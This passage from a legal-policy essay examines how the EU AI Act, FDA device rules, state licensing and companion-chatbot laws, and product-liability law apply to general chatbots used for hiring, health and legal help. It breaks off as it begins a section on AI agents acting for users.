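Much product law depends on a product's intended purpose, which is the use its provider states in instructions, marketing and technical documents. NJOY's e-cigarettes stayed out of drug law because the company did not sell them as a treatment. A scalpel and a craft knife may have the same blade, but the scalpel is a medical device because its maker sells it for surgery.

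Regulators have good reasons to start with a product's intended purpose. A manufacturer can test a product only for particular uses, and different uses need different tests. A surgeon's blade, unlike a hobbyist's, must be sterile. Starting with intended purpose also puts the cost of testing on the company that invites a use. Since a seller could avoid that cost by not mentioning obvious uses, product law often makes manufacturers plan for foreseeable misuse as well.

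A general chatbot has no single intended purpose. The user chooses one with each request, and the same unaltered product may write a birthday poem, summarize a lease, or rank job applicants. Testing it for one use reveals little about how it will perform in another, because a chatbot that ranks applicants fairly may still mark exams badly. A regulator could conclude that the chatbot has no particular purpose, which leaves it outside every category that depends on use, or that it has every purpose, which puts it in all of them. The EU's AI Act has had to deal with both interpretations.

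### From a list of uses to a chapter on models

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, nineteen months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Both the proposal and the final Act sort AI systems by what people use them for. The Commission's overview of the law, *AI Act*, describes four levels of risk.

| Level | What puts a system there | Main consequence | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
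| Unacceptable risk | One of nine practices, such as social scoring | Ban | February 2025 for eight practices, 2 December 2026 for the ninth |
| High risk | A use on the Act's list, such as sorting CVs, or a safety role in a product that already needs outside checks | Risk management, testing, documentation, human oversight | 2 December 2027 for listed uses, 2 August 2028 for products |
| Limited risk | Talking to people, or generating text, images, audio or video | Providers must tell people they are dealing with AI and mark what it generates | 2 August 2026, with four more months for existing systems to start marking |
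| Minimal risk | Everything else | Almost none | |

In December 2022 the member states' governments proposed a version of the bill that would have extended some high-risk duties to any general-purpose system that customers might put to a high-risk use. A provider could have avoided those duties by excluding all high-risk uses in its instructions, but only if it did so in good faith and did not have sufficient reason to expect misuse.

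Members of the European Parliament wanted duties for the underlying models instead. France, Germany and Italy resisted binding rules on models until late in 2023, and in December the negotiators agreed on a separate chapter for them. The law therefore regulates AI systems by their risks and general-purpose AI models by their capabilities, as the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) explains.

The Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, such as OpenAI's GPT models. A general-purpose AI system is a product built on such a model that can serve many purposes, such as ChatGPT. The chapter's duties apply to the model regardless of the intended purpose its provider states. AI agents, which carry out tasks over several steps with limited supervision, have no separate category and are treated like any other AI system.

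### What model developers owe

Every provider of a general-purpose AI model has had four duties since August 2025, but for models already on sale by then, providers have until August 2027 to comply.

1. Keep technical documentation on the model and its training, and give it to regulators on request.
2. Give companies that build products on the model the information they need to understand its abilities and limits.
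3. Adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law.
4. Publish a summary of the content used for training.

Providers that release a model under a free and open-source licence are exempt from the first two of these duties, unless the model is classed as having "systemic risk". Providers of models with systemic risk must also test them, including by simulating attacks, assess and reduce large-scale dangers, report serious incidents, and protect the models against theft and tampering. The Act's general enforcement date was 2 August 2026, according to EUbusiness' *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements* (2026). Since then, the Commission has been able to fine model providers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

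### The computing threshold

A model belongs to the stricter class if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Since that is difficult to measure, the Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic that computer chips perform. Running at full speed, 10,000 chips that each perform 10¹⁵ operations a second would reach that threshold in just under twelve days.

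A company that disagrees with the result can contest it.

1. It must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will.
2. With the notice, it can argue that this model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics.
3. If the Commission finds the argument too weak, the model stays in the stricter class.

The Commission can also add a model below the threshold to the class, for example because it has a great many users. The provider can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons.

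Like the presumption of employment for platform workers, this presumption requires the company to disprove something that regulators would struggle to prove. It is much easier to trigger because it depends on a count of operations rather than an argument about "direction and control", and a company can't lower the count by rewriting its marketing. However, computing power is only a proxy for ability, and developers keep finding ways to get more ability from the same amount, such as training a small model on a larger one's answers. The Commission can change the threshold, but each change takes time.

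In an open letter described in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), three civil society groups complain that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves. The groups want the EU to be able to check claims about computing power and test results.

### A voluntary code

The chapter is short, and phrases such as "assess and mitigate" leave developers unsure how much they must do. Independent experts therefore drafted a code of practice, which the Commission published in July 2025. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, the last of which applies only to models with systemic risk. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral signed the code, xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

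Signing the code gives a company an accepted way to show that it complies with the law, and a company that hasn't signed must find another. But the code carries less legal weight than a harmonised standard, a technical standard that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. A company that meets a harmonised standard is presumed to comply with the law. By October 2026 the Commission had not requested any such standards for general-purpose models, according to the European Parliament.

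Signatories also need help interpreting the code. One commitment requires them to divide responsibility for systemic risk among four roles: oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) is devoted to interpreting that commitment and includes a checklist.

The chapter has already given the Commission some leverage. Uuk reports that in November 2026 the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details about recent safety incidents, including how many there had been and what the companies had changed since. But these duties don't determine whether an employer may let a chatbot choose whom to interview, which still depends on the Act's list of uses.

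### When a general chatbot counts as high-risk

The Act defines intended purpose as the use the provider specifies in its instructions, sales materials, statements and technical documents. It defines "reasonably foreseeable misuse" as use outside that purpose. Both definitions are in *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up text of the Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke. On a narrow reading, a company whose chatbot sorts CVs well has not made a recruitment tool if it never mentions recruitment.

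The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) reject that reading. Paragraph 12 covers multi-purpose systems, including general-purpose ones. If a provider presents such a system as "broadly applicable across a generality of contexts and functions" and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the intended purpose includes those uses and the system is high-risk. This holds especially where the uses are feasible and foreseeable given the system's capabilities.

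A disclaimer in the terms of service is not enough if the provider's examples or product positioning promote the excluded use. The provider has to describe any limits clearly, concretely and coherently in all its materials. DLA Piper's *EU Commission draft guidelines on classification of "high-risk" AI systems* (2026) describes this as, in effect, a presumption that broadly marketed systems have high-risk purposes, which "may set a high bar". The law firm notes that many providers explicitly advertise their general products for human resources, legal research and public-sector decisions, all of which overlap with areas on the high-risk list.

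The guidelines were due in February 2026. The Commission published the draft on 19 May and took comments until 23 July. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) still described the text as a draft on 30 July, and the Commission does not appear to have adopted a final version by early December. A final version would not be binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the law authoritatively.

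### When the customer becomes the provider

The Act's heaviest duties fall on the provider, the company that develops a system or has it developed and markets it under its own name. A business that uses the system is a deployer and has fewer duties. Article 25 moves the provider's duties to somebody else in three situations:

- A company puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market.
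- A company substantially modifies a high-risk system, and it remains high-risk.
- A company changes the intended purpose of a system that was not high-risk, such as a general chatbot, so that it becomes high-risk.

The original provider then stops being the provider of that particular system, but it must help the new provider. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act to specify what this help includes. The original provider must hand over enough technical documentation to assess compliance, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give targeted access for testing. It can now be fined if it doesn't.

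The legislators also kept an exemption for any provider that has clearly specified that its system "is not to be changed into a high-risk AI system". Such a provider does not have to cooperate with its successor or give it documents.

### Ranking job applicants with a general chatbot

Suppose a haulage firm receives 400 applications for ten jobs. Its personnel manager pastes the CVs into a general-purpose chatbot, asks it to score each one out of 100, and interviews the top 30 applicants.

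The Act's high-risk list includes selecting job applicants. The Act exempts some systems that only do narrow procedural or preparatory work, so the firm could probably use a tool to put the CVs into a standard format or to spot duplicates. But according to DLA Piper, the test in the draft guidelines is whether a system "materially influences" a decision, and tools that score or rank candidates usually do. The manager's final say over the ten jobs changes little, since nobody looks at the other 370 applicants. The firm also can't avoid the category by splitting the work between several tools, because the assessment covers their combined effect.

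Each party's obligations depend on how the vendor has described its chatbot. The table applies Paragraph 12 and Article 25 to three sets of marketing materials, as if the high-risk rules were already in force.

| | Broad materials | Mixed materials | Consistent materials |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the vendor tells customers | "One assistant for all your work", with no limits | The terms of service forbid use in hiring, but a sales video shows the chatbot shortlisting candidates | Every document rules out assessing job applicants, and no example suggests it |
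| The chatbot as sold | High-risk | High-risk | Not high-risk |
| The vendor | Provider | Provider | No high-risk duties, and no duty to help the firm |
| The haulage firm | Deployer | Deployer | Provider and deployer |

If its materials describe the chatbot's uses broadly, the vendor must manage the risks of using it in recruitment, check the training data for bias, and document the system. It must also build in record-keeping and human oversight, and register the system in an EU database. Before selling the system, the vendor must assess whether it meets all the requirements. For recruitment tools, the vendor can do this assessment itself.

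The firm has fewer duties. It must follow the instructions, put a competent person in charge of oversight, feed in relevant data, keep the logs for at least six months and tell applicants that it uses the system. A rejected applicant can ask what part the chatbot played in the decision. The Act also requires some deployers, mainly public bodies, lenders and insurers, to assess the effect on people's fundamental rights before using such a system.

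The division is the same when the vendor's materials conflict, because the sales video outweighs the ban in the terms of service. The firm still faces some risk, since the vendor could close its account for breaking the contract, and a deployer that ignores the instructions for use breaches its own duty under the Act.

If the vendor's materials are consistent, almost all the responsibility shifts to the haulage firm. It would have to document the system and test it for bias while knowing nothing about its training, and the vendor could refuse to help. Few employers could do this, so a firm that wants to obey the law would have to stop ranking applicants with the chatbot or buy a dedicated recruitment tool whose vendor accepts the provider's role. That outcome is sensible if the firm knows the rule, but a manager with a chatbot subscription may never have heard of Article 25.

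It is also unclear whether typing a request counts as changing a product's intended purpose. DLA Piper thinks the user of a general system decides its purpose, and so may take on the provider's duties. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25, which may settle the point. If a request is not enough, neither the vendor with consistent materials nor the firm using the chatbot is a high-risk provider, even though the chatbot's output determined who gets an interview.

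Supervision also varies, because the 2026 amendment gave the Commission's AI Office sole authority over most systems whose developer also made the underlying model. The AI Office would therefore supervise the vendor if it sells a chatbot running on its own model, while national authorities would supervise the haulage firm.

### Too broad, or too easy to draft around

Paragraph 12 could cover many products. A vendor that forgets to exclude high-risk uses has formally made a system for marking exams, scoring credit, assessing asylum claims and every other use on the list. The vendor would have to show that the chatbot is accurate and fair in each of these uses, including ones no customer has tried. That is hard to reconcile with the draft's statement that the high-risk category is "limited and proportionate".

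Paragraph 12 also faces the legal objection that guidelines cannot amend a statute. The Act makes a system high-risk because of what its provider intends, and it treats foreseeable misuse separately. Paragraph 12 relies on what is feasible and foreseeable, which brings the chatbot's abilities into a test of the provider's intentions. The Commission can reply that a use is misuse only if it falls outside the stated purpose, and that no use falls outside the purpose of a product offered for everything. This reply works well against a vendor that advertises a tool for "all your work", but less well against one that has described its chatbot modestly and mentioned recruitment in neither its examples nor its exclusions.

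The opposite worry is that careful vendors will escape the high-risk duties, and that the companies with the best lawyers will gain most. A legal department can exclude every use on the high-risk list in all of the vendor's documents and remove the recruitment video. The product and its customers would stay the same, but the duties would pass to employers who know far less about the model. Under the exemption in Article 25, the exclusions would also free the vendor from having to help those employers.

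Paragraph 12 does stop the crudest version, in which the small print excludes a use that the advertising promotes. But it covers only what the provider publishes, and the provider may also have usage data showing that thousands of customers rank applicants with the product. The governments' 2022 text covered this case, since it would have voided an exclusion if the provider had sufficient reason to expect misuse. Neither Paragraph 12 nor Article 25 has an equivalent condition.

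Elsewhere in the 2026 amendment, the legislators wrote a ban that depends on more than a system's intended purpose. Since 2 December 2026 the Act has banned AI systems built to make realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. It also bans any system that foreseeably and reproducibly produces such material and lacks reasonable safeguards, whatever its provider says it is for. The European Parliament and Council list refusal training, filters and abuse detection among the possible safeguards.

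A similar rule for recruitment would be harder to write. An image generator can refuse to undress a person in a photograph, but a request to compare ten CVs could come from a recruiter, a careers adviser or a student practising for interviews. Vendors could still look for accounts that score hundreds of applicants, though they would have to monitor what their customers do.

### The postponement

None of this has been tested in practice, because the high-risk rules do not yet apply. They were due to apply to the listed uses from 2 August 2026 and to AI in regulated products from 2 August 2027. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 (the Digital Omnibus on AI) postponed these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. It took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the first of the original dates.

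The European Parliament and Council said the main reason for the delay was that companies lacked the tools to comply. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and published their first standard for the Act, on quality management, only in October 2026. Many member states were also late in setting up their authorities. IAPP's *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays* reports that more than 110 European businesses had lobbied for a two-year pause, largely because of the missing standards and guidance.

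The complaint was fair, since a company can't easily prove that it meets a requirement nobody has put into technical terms. But until December 2027, job applicants will have to rely on discrimination and data protection law alone. The FDA similarly postponed its authorisation requirement for e-cigarettes, and teenage use grew fastest while the requirement was on hold. Chatbots may not follow that pattern, but employers will have had five years to build them into recruitment before the rules apply.

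Some systems will have even longer to comply. The Act exempts high-risk systems that are on the market before the new dates until their design changes significantly, although systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. A machine that stays the same for ten years could be exempt for its whole life. Chatbot vendors replace the underlying model every few months, so their exemption should be short if regulators count a new model as a significant design change.

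## Chatbots that act as therapist, doctor, lawyer or friend

When a haulage firm ranks applicants with a chatbot, regulators can find the firm. People who ask a chatbot about their own lives usually have nobody between them and the software. Suppose a tenant who takes antidepressants asks a general chatbot whether to halve her dose because the pills make her sick. She then uses it to get through a panic attack, draft a reply to an eviction notice, and chat until she feels less lonely. A doctor, a therapist and a lawyer would each have needed a licence to give her this help, though a friend would not. An app sold as a treatment for depression would have been a medical device.

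Four bodies of law could apply to the chatbot. Three impose duties, while the fourth, the rules on publishers, protects a company from being sued.

| Legal category | Trigger | Why a general chatbot may miss it |
|---|---|---|
| Medical device | The maker intends the product to diagnose, treat or prevent disease | The maker says it offers information or supports wellness |
| Licensed profession | Somebody practises medicine, therapy or law, usually by advising on an individual case | The rules were written for people, and the company says it sells software |
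| Publisher | A user wrote the content, or the content is protected speech | The company's own model writes the answers, and it is disputed whether they are speech |
| Product | A defect in something sold commercially injures somebody | Courts have often treated software as a service and words as ideas |

OpenAI said in January 2026 that more than 230 million people a week ask ChatGPT about health or wellness. MedTech Dive cites a study in which nearly a quarter of people who use large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, had used one for their mental health. OpenAI also estimated in October 2025 that 0.15 percent of its weekly users had conversations with clear signs of suicidal planning or intent. That is 1.2 million of its 800 million weekly users, although the company's detection software can misread a conversation. There are fewer figures on legal questions, but the need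 for legal help is large. In a 2021 survey for the Legal Services Corporation, which funds legal aid in the United States, low-income Americans had received too little help or none with 92 percent of their serious civil legal problems.

### Medical devices and wellness products

The American definition of a medical device can cover software. In 2016 Congress excluded from this definition software that encourages a healthy lifestyle and is unrelated to disease, according to the FDA's *General Wellness* (2026). Software that links healthy habits to a lower risk of a chronic disease is still legally a device, but the FDA chooses not to enforce the device rules against it. Both kinds of product must be low risk to benefit from this policy, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Oversight of General Wellness Products* (2026).

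Whether an app is regulated as a device therefore depends heavily on the wording of its claims. The FDA's guidance allows claims to promote relaxation or manage stress, according to Northeastern University's *New Published FDA Guidance* (2026). An app that offers breathing exercises for stress can be sold without review, but the same app is a device if it claims to treat an anxiety disorder. The FDA updated this guidance in January 2026, mainly to cover smartwatches and other wearables, and did not specifically address AI.

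OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health the same month. People can give it their medical records and ask it to explain test results, but OpenAI says it is not intended for diagnosis or treatment. The Petrie-Flom Center's *Health AI Chatbots are Legally Medical Devices* (2026) argues that this disclaimer should not keep the product from counting as a medical device. The FDA can regulate one medical function of a product even if the others are harmless. To determine what a maker intends, it can consider the product's design and the maker's knowledge of how customers use it, as well as advertising. OpenAI knows that people ask about their symptoms. The paper argues that if OpenAI has not built the product to stop them, it intends the product for diagnosis.

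The FDA does have this power to look past the label, but the last step of the argument is too broad. It would also cover search engines, whose owners know that people use them to diagnose themselves and do little to stop it. The argument is stronger for software that reads a person's own blood tests than for software that finds the same web pages for everyone. Marty Makary, then the FDA's commissioner, did not make this distinction in January 2026. MeriTalk's *FDA Issues AI Guidance for Wearables, Decision Support Tools* quotes him as saying that if a product was "simply providing information like ChatGPT or Google", the agency was "not going to outrun that lion". He said the FDA would still guard against major safety concerns.

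In practice, the FDA treats a chatbot marketed for no specific use as having no medical purpose, whereas the European Commission's draft guidelines on the AI Act would usually treat it as having high-risk purposes. But Makary was describing how the FDA would use its discretion, so a later commissioner could decide otherwise without a new statute.

### The FDA's steps on mental-health chatbots

In November 2025 an FDA advisory committee spent a day discussing mental-health devices that use generative AI. The chair began by excluding broadly available AI tools, according to the FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025). The committee instead considered a hypothetical prescription chatbot for adults with major depression who refused to see a therapist. The FDA's *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2025) reports that members saw benefits,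 especially in rural areas, and wanted good trials, crisis alerts and a doctor's assessment before anyone used the device.

Several outside speakers discussed products already in use. Thomas Hull of Slingshot AI, which makes a psychology app called Ash, said that existing policy covered the main risks of low-risk wellness tools and that Ash repeatedly tells users it cannot diagnose them. Diana Zuckerman, president of the National Center for Health Research, replied that wellness and mental-health products overlap, because a vulnerable user can move quickly from a mild problem to a crisis. Her objection applies to any test based on intended purpose, because the maker chooses the purpose once, before the sale, and the user's condition can change during a conversation.

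In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper on generative AI in medical devices. According to *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026), the FDA suggests rating each function on two scales. One runs from giving information, through telling the user what to do, to acting without supervision. The other measures how much harm a wrong answer could cause. An answer to the tenant's question about her dose could rank fairly high on both, whereas a breathing exercise would rank low. According to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the FDA accepts that an instruction still counts as one when "talk to your doctor" is added.

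The paper also considers testing such devices in somewhat the way medical schools and licensing boards test doctors. A device would first be given standard tests of its clinical knowledge and safety, and then be tested with real or simulated patients. The FDA might accept more uncertainty before a device goes on sale if the maker monitors it closely afterwards.

The Chamber supports the two scales but warns that a grid with sharp lines would lead manufacturers to "design around category boundaries". It wants duties to rise gradually with risk, which would reduce the reward for staying just below a line but make it harder for a company to tell in advance which duties applied. RAPS's *GenAI* counts more than 500 comments with widely differing advice. Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns* reports that some lawyers doubt the FDA has authority over software that can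 do a doctor's job. The FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* leaves open whether the agency would need new powers.

By September 2026 the FDA had authorised more than 1,500 devices containing AI, but none that used generative AI. A few companies are testing generative AI devices in an FDA pilot that does not require prior authorisation while they collect data. One of them, Limbic, offers cognitive behavioural therapy over the phone with an AI voice. A lawyer quoted in MedTech Dive says most generative AI tools in health care are "dancing around the FDA-regulated space", for example by doing administrative work. The chatbots that most people use for health advice remain outside the proposals.

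### Licences for therapists, doctors and lawyers

States license professions, so they can act where the FDA does not. The Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0054*, in force since August 2025, bars companies from offering therapy to the public through AI unless a licensed professional conducts it. According to Baker Botts' *Illinois Enacts First-in-the-Nation Guardrails on AI Therapy*, therapists may use AI for scheduling, billing and record-keeping, but they may not leave conversations with patients to it. The state can fine violators up to $10,000 per violation.

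The Illinois law does not cover self-help material that makes no claim to be therapy, so a general chatbot can probably still discuss panic attacks with people there if its maker doesn't advertise it as a therapist. Slingshot stopped offering Ash in Illinois because of the law. Psychologists had helped to design Ash, and its users were left with chatbots that were not designed for mental health support. The law may still have protected people from apps that made false promises, but a ban on such promises would do that too. California passed such a ban in 2025. It forbids AI products to imply that a licensed health professional is giving the advice. Researchers told the FDA's committee that many chatbots claimed to be licensed therapists.

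Utah has taken the opposite approach with medical AI. In January 2026 it waived some of its rules so that an AI system from the start-up Doctronic could renew certain prescriptions without a doctor approving each one. Doctors check the first batch of renewals in each class of drug. This is close to a licence for software, but it covers only renewals, where a doctor has already made the diagnosis. Answering the tenant's question about changing her dose would need much more judgment.

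Rules against practicing law without a license usually apply to advice about a particular person's case. In 1967 New York's highest court allowed Norman Dacey, who was not a lawyer, to sell a book of forms and instructions for avoiding probate, the court process for settling a dead person's estate. The book gave all its readers the same advice, and Dacey had no relationship with any of them. A chatbot that reads a tenant's eviction notice and drafts her reply is much closer to a lawyer than to Dacey's book.

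Regulators have mostly avoided the question of whether software can practise law. In 2024 the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, accused DoNotPay of advertising a "robot lawyer" without testing whether it performed like one. The company paid $193,000. The agency has much less to object to when a general chatbot isn't advertised this way.

Human volunteers have faced more legal obstacles than chatbots. The non-profit Upsolve wanted to train people without law degrees to take poor New Yorkers through a one-page form for answering debt-collection lawsuits. A judge protected the programme in 2022 on free-speech grounds, but in September 2025 the Second Circuit withdrew that protection and told the judge to apply a less demanding standard. Meanwhile, a New Yorker can ask a chatbot about the same form without any licensing body intervening.

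### California's category for companion chatbots

Nobody needs a licence to be a friend, so no existing professional rule covers a chatbot that acts as one. California's Senate Bill 243, signed in October 2025, created a dedicated category for companion chatbots. *California SB-243* defines them as systems that give "adaptive, human-like responses" and are "capable of meeting a user's social needs", including by showing human-like features and keeping up a relationship over several conversations.

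This test is broad because it depends on what the chatbot can do. A maker can't avoid it by saying that its product is for work. The law excludes bots used only for purposes such as customer service, but a general chatbot that remembers its users and chats about their day is hard to exclude. VonCannon, Ferraro and Canter warned in *New Calif. Chatbot Bill May Make AI Assistants Into Liabilities* that the test might also cover ordinary website chatbots and virtual assistants.

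The duties are much lighter than those of a therapist. Since January 2026 an operator has had to do the following:

- tell users that they are talking to AI, if a reasonable person could think otherwise;
- have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts, such as referring them to a crisis line;
- remind users it knows to be minors, at least every three hours, to take a break and that the chatbot is not human;
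- take reasonable steps to keep sexually explicit images away from those minors.

Annual reports to the state on crisis referrals start in July 2027. An injured user can sue for at least $1,000 per violation. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* notes that New York had already passed similar rules on disclosure and safety, though without special protection for minors.

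The Californian law does not regulate the quality of the advice. An operator could comply fully while its chatbot gave the tenant a dangerous answer about her pills. On the same day, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill that would have kept companion chatbots from children if the chatbots were foreseeably capable of certain harms, such as encouraging self-harm. Newsom objected that the bill might amount to a ban on chatbots for minors, which is a reasonable concern because few developers could promise that a model would never produce a given kind of answer. State laws of both kinds also face a federal threat, because President Trump ordered the Justice Department in December 2025 to challenge state AI laws that the administration considers too burdensome.

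### The Garcia ruling on products and speech

Section 230, the law that Airbnb invoked against Santa Monica, gives websites strong protection from liability for other people's posts. That protection is harder to claim for a chatbot's answer, because the company's own model writes it. Two of the law's original sponsors, Ron Wyden and Chris Cox, have said that it does not protect generative AI. When Character Technologies, which runs an app of role-playing chatbots, was sued over a boy's death, its defense relied mainly on freedom of speech.

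Sewell Setzer III was 14 when he began using the app in 2023. He talked mostly to chatbots that imitated characters from Game of Thrones, and to one that played a licensed therapist. He became withdrawn and died by suicide in February 2024. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its founders and Google, which had provided the company with computing services and later licensed its technology. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), Judge Anne Conway of the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida let most of the case go ahead. At that early stage, she had to assume that Garcia's allegations were true.

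Whether the app was a product mattered because a company is strictly liable for a defective product, so the victim does not have to prove carelessness. Courts have generally refused to treat ideas and words as products, and parents who blamed violent video games for a killing have lost on that ground. But in 2022 a Florida court treated Lyft's app as a product when a person hit by a Lyft driver claimed that the app had distracted the driver. Conway likewise held that the chatbot app was a product so far as Garcia's claims arose from defects in its design rather than from the ideas in the conversations. The alleged defects included the lack of age checks or any way to report problems or block indecent content, and human mannerisms such as typed hesitations.

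Conway also declined to dismiss the case on free-speech grounds. She accepted that the company could rely on its users' right to receive speech, but found that it had not explained why words strung together by a language model are speech, beyond comparing them with video games and social media, where people choose the message. She was "not prepared" to decide at that stage that the model's words were speech.

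AEI's *Free Speech or Culpable Conduct* describes the precedents behind the company's defence, in which courts rejected similar claims against older media. The free-speech group FIRE, on its page about *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, calls Conway's treatment of the issue cursory. In the blog post *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, law professor Eric Goldman suggests that early victories like this may give plaintiffs false hope, but also that a flood of such lawsuits could destroy the AI industry.

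The distinction between design and ideas is easy to apply to a missing age check but much harder to apply to the rest of a chatbot, where the company's design choices take effect through the words. A typed "um" is both a design feature and part of the text, and so is a trained tendency to agree with the user. Treating every harmful answer as a design defect would remove the protection for ideas, while treating none as a defect would free the company from responsibility for most of what its product does. The case will not resolve this question, because Character Technologies and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle with Garcia and other families. Character Technologies had already stopped offering open-ended chats to people under 18.

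### The EU's liability rules for software

The EU's new product liability directive covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and defines software as a product, whether people download it or use it online. An injured person has to show that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the company was careless. Harm includes medically recognised damage to mental health.

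Several rules in the directive weaken the defences that chatbot companies usually raise. Courts must consider reasonably foreseeable use as well as intended use, so stating that a chatbot is "not intended for medical advice" is not a complete defence. A company cannot exclude its liability by contract. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court can presume a defect or its link to the injury once the victim has shown that it is likely, though the company may try to disprove it.

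However, the directive's preamble says that information is not a product. This follows the reasoning of a 2021 case about an Austrian newspaper, whose health column recommended leaving grated horseradish on sore joints for two to five hours instead of two to five minutes. A reader followed the advice and suffered a skin reaction. The European Court of Justice held that the bad advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. If a chatbot made the same mistake, a court could treat it as either faulty software or a source of wrong information. The directive also doesn't cover purely financial loss, so the tenant would have no claim under it if she lost the flat because of a bad draft.

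### Three remedies for one conversation

The three main remedies can be compared by applying each to the tenant's requests.

| Request | Professional rule | Companion category | Liability after harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Should I halve my dose? | Only a doctor or another licensed professional may advise her | No rule on the advice | A claim if she is injured and can show a defect |
| Help with a panic attack | Only a therapist, if the company offers it as therapy | A crisis procedure if she mentions suicide | A claim for psychological injury, at least in the EU |
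| Reply to an eviction notice | Only a lawyer may advise her | No rule | Usually none, because the loss is financial |
| Company for the evening | No rule | She must be told it is AI if that is unclear | A claim if the design causes an injury, as Garcia alleged |

The professional rule protects people best from bad advice, but it was written for humans. Software can't be a bar exam candidate or lose its livelihood for misconduct, so strict enforcement would ban the service unless a professional checked every answer. The companion category costs companies little to comply with and covers the role of friend, the only one of the four that doesn't belong to a profession. Liability doesn't depend on classifying the chatbot correctly beforehand, and it gives companies a reason to fix dangers that legislators never thought of. But it comes too late for the person who was hurt, and a settlement can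 leave the law unclear, as in Garcia.

The remedies can also conflict. Under a 2008 Supreme Court decision, full FDA approval of a high-risk device blocks most state lawsuits over its design. Michael Abrams of the campaign group Public Citizen warned the FDA's committee that companies could shield themselves behind an authorisation. Classifying a chatbot as a device might therefore get it tested but make it harder for injured patients to sue. Groups representing doctors and hospitals have asked the FDA to hold developers responsible for generative AI devices, arguing that developers are best placed to evaluate them (Vaidya, 2026, *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*).

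### Whether strict rules would deprive people of help

Opponents of strict classification point to people who have no doctor, therapist or lawyer. Without a chatbot's draft, the tenant may miss the deadline and lose by default. There is also evidence that a carefully built chatbot can help. Dartmouth College researchers ran a randomised trial of Therabot, a therapy chatbot trained on expert-written material, and found that its users' symptoms of depression, anxiety and eating disorders improved markedly. The comparison group was on a waiting list, which the FDA's committee thought was not ideal because some of the benefit may come simply from getting attention.

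Critics reply that this evidence concerns a specialised product, and that wrong advice can be worse than none. Petrie-Flom argues that poorer users are more likely to describe their symptoms in ways that lead to a wrong answer, and have more reason to accept a false all-clear because a doctor's visit is expensive. An Oxford-led experiment by Andrew Bean and colleagues supports the point about mistakes. They gave about 1,300 people descriptions of medical problems. Language models from 2024 named a relevant condition in about 95 percent of cases when given the full description, but people using the same models did so in fewer than 35 percent, no better than people who used whatever they normally would. Newer models may ask better questions, but a high score on a medical exam is still weak evidence that a chatbot will help someone who leaves out an important symptom.

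Which side is right depends on what people would do without the chatbot, and that differs between the tenant's requests. Many people with a debt or an eviction notice never see a lawyer, so a fairly good draft is probably a gain. But the tenant already has a doctor who prescribed the pills, so a confident answer about the dose may replace a safer phone call. A rule could require a chatbot to send her back to the prescriber about the dose while leaving it free to explain side effects. The FDA's two scales suggest a similar approach, but they would apply only to products that count as devices.

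The law also discourages companies from finding out whether their chatbots work. If a company runs a trial of its chatbot for depression and advertises the result, the chatbot legally becomes a medical device, while a competitor that never runs a trial can keep offering emotional support. E-cigarette makers had the same reason not to study whether their products helped smokers quit.

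## AI agents that act on a user's behalf

An AI agent can cause harm directly because it acts through tools such as a web browser, an email account or a saved payment card, whereas a chatbot's bad advice does harm only if someone follows it. When software buys things, makes bookings, signs up for services and sends messages, the rules on contracts, payments and access to other people's computers matter more than the rules on giving advice.

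Suppose a woman in Chicago asks an agent to book her a return flight to San José, the capital of Costa Rica, for under $600. The agent logs in to her account on an airline's website, accepts the airline's terms and pays $540 with her saved card. Three days later she notices that the ticket is to San Jose, California.

*Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes a real experiment that went wrong in similar ways. In 2025 the AI company Anthropic let its model Claude run an office vending machine, and Claude sold metal cubes below cost. An improved version did much better there, but at the Wall Street Journal's offices it lost more than $1,000, gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish. Newer models are more capable, so the experiment is poor evidence of how often agents fail now, but it shows what kinds of dispute to expect.

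### The legal meaning of "agent"

In law, an agent is a person who agrees to act for someone else, the principal, under the principal's control. Agents must be loyal, follow instructions and take reasonable care, and the principal can sue if they don't. Software cannot agree to any of this and has no money to pay damages. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential 2006 summary of American case law, therefore calls computer programs "instrumentalities of the persons who use them".

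The company that runs the software is a legal person, so it could be the woman's agent, but it may deny that role in its terms of service. Four existing categories nearly fit the arrangement.

| Category | What it would mean for the ticket | Where the fit fails |
|---|---|---|
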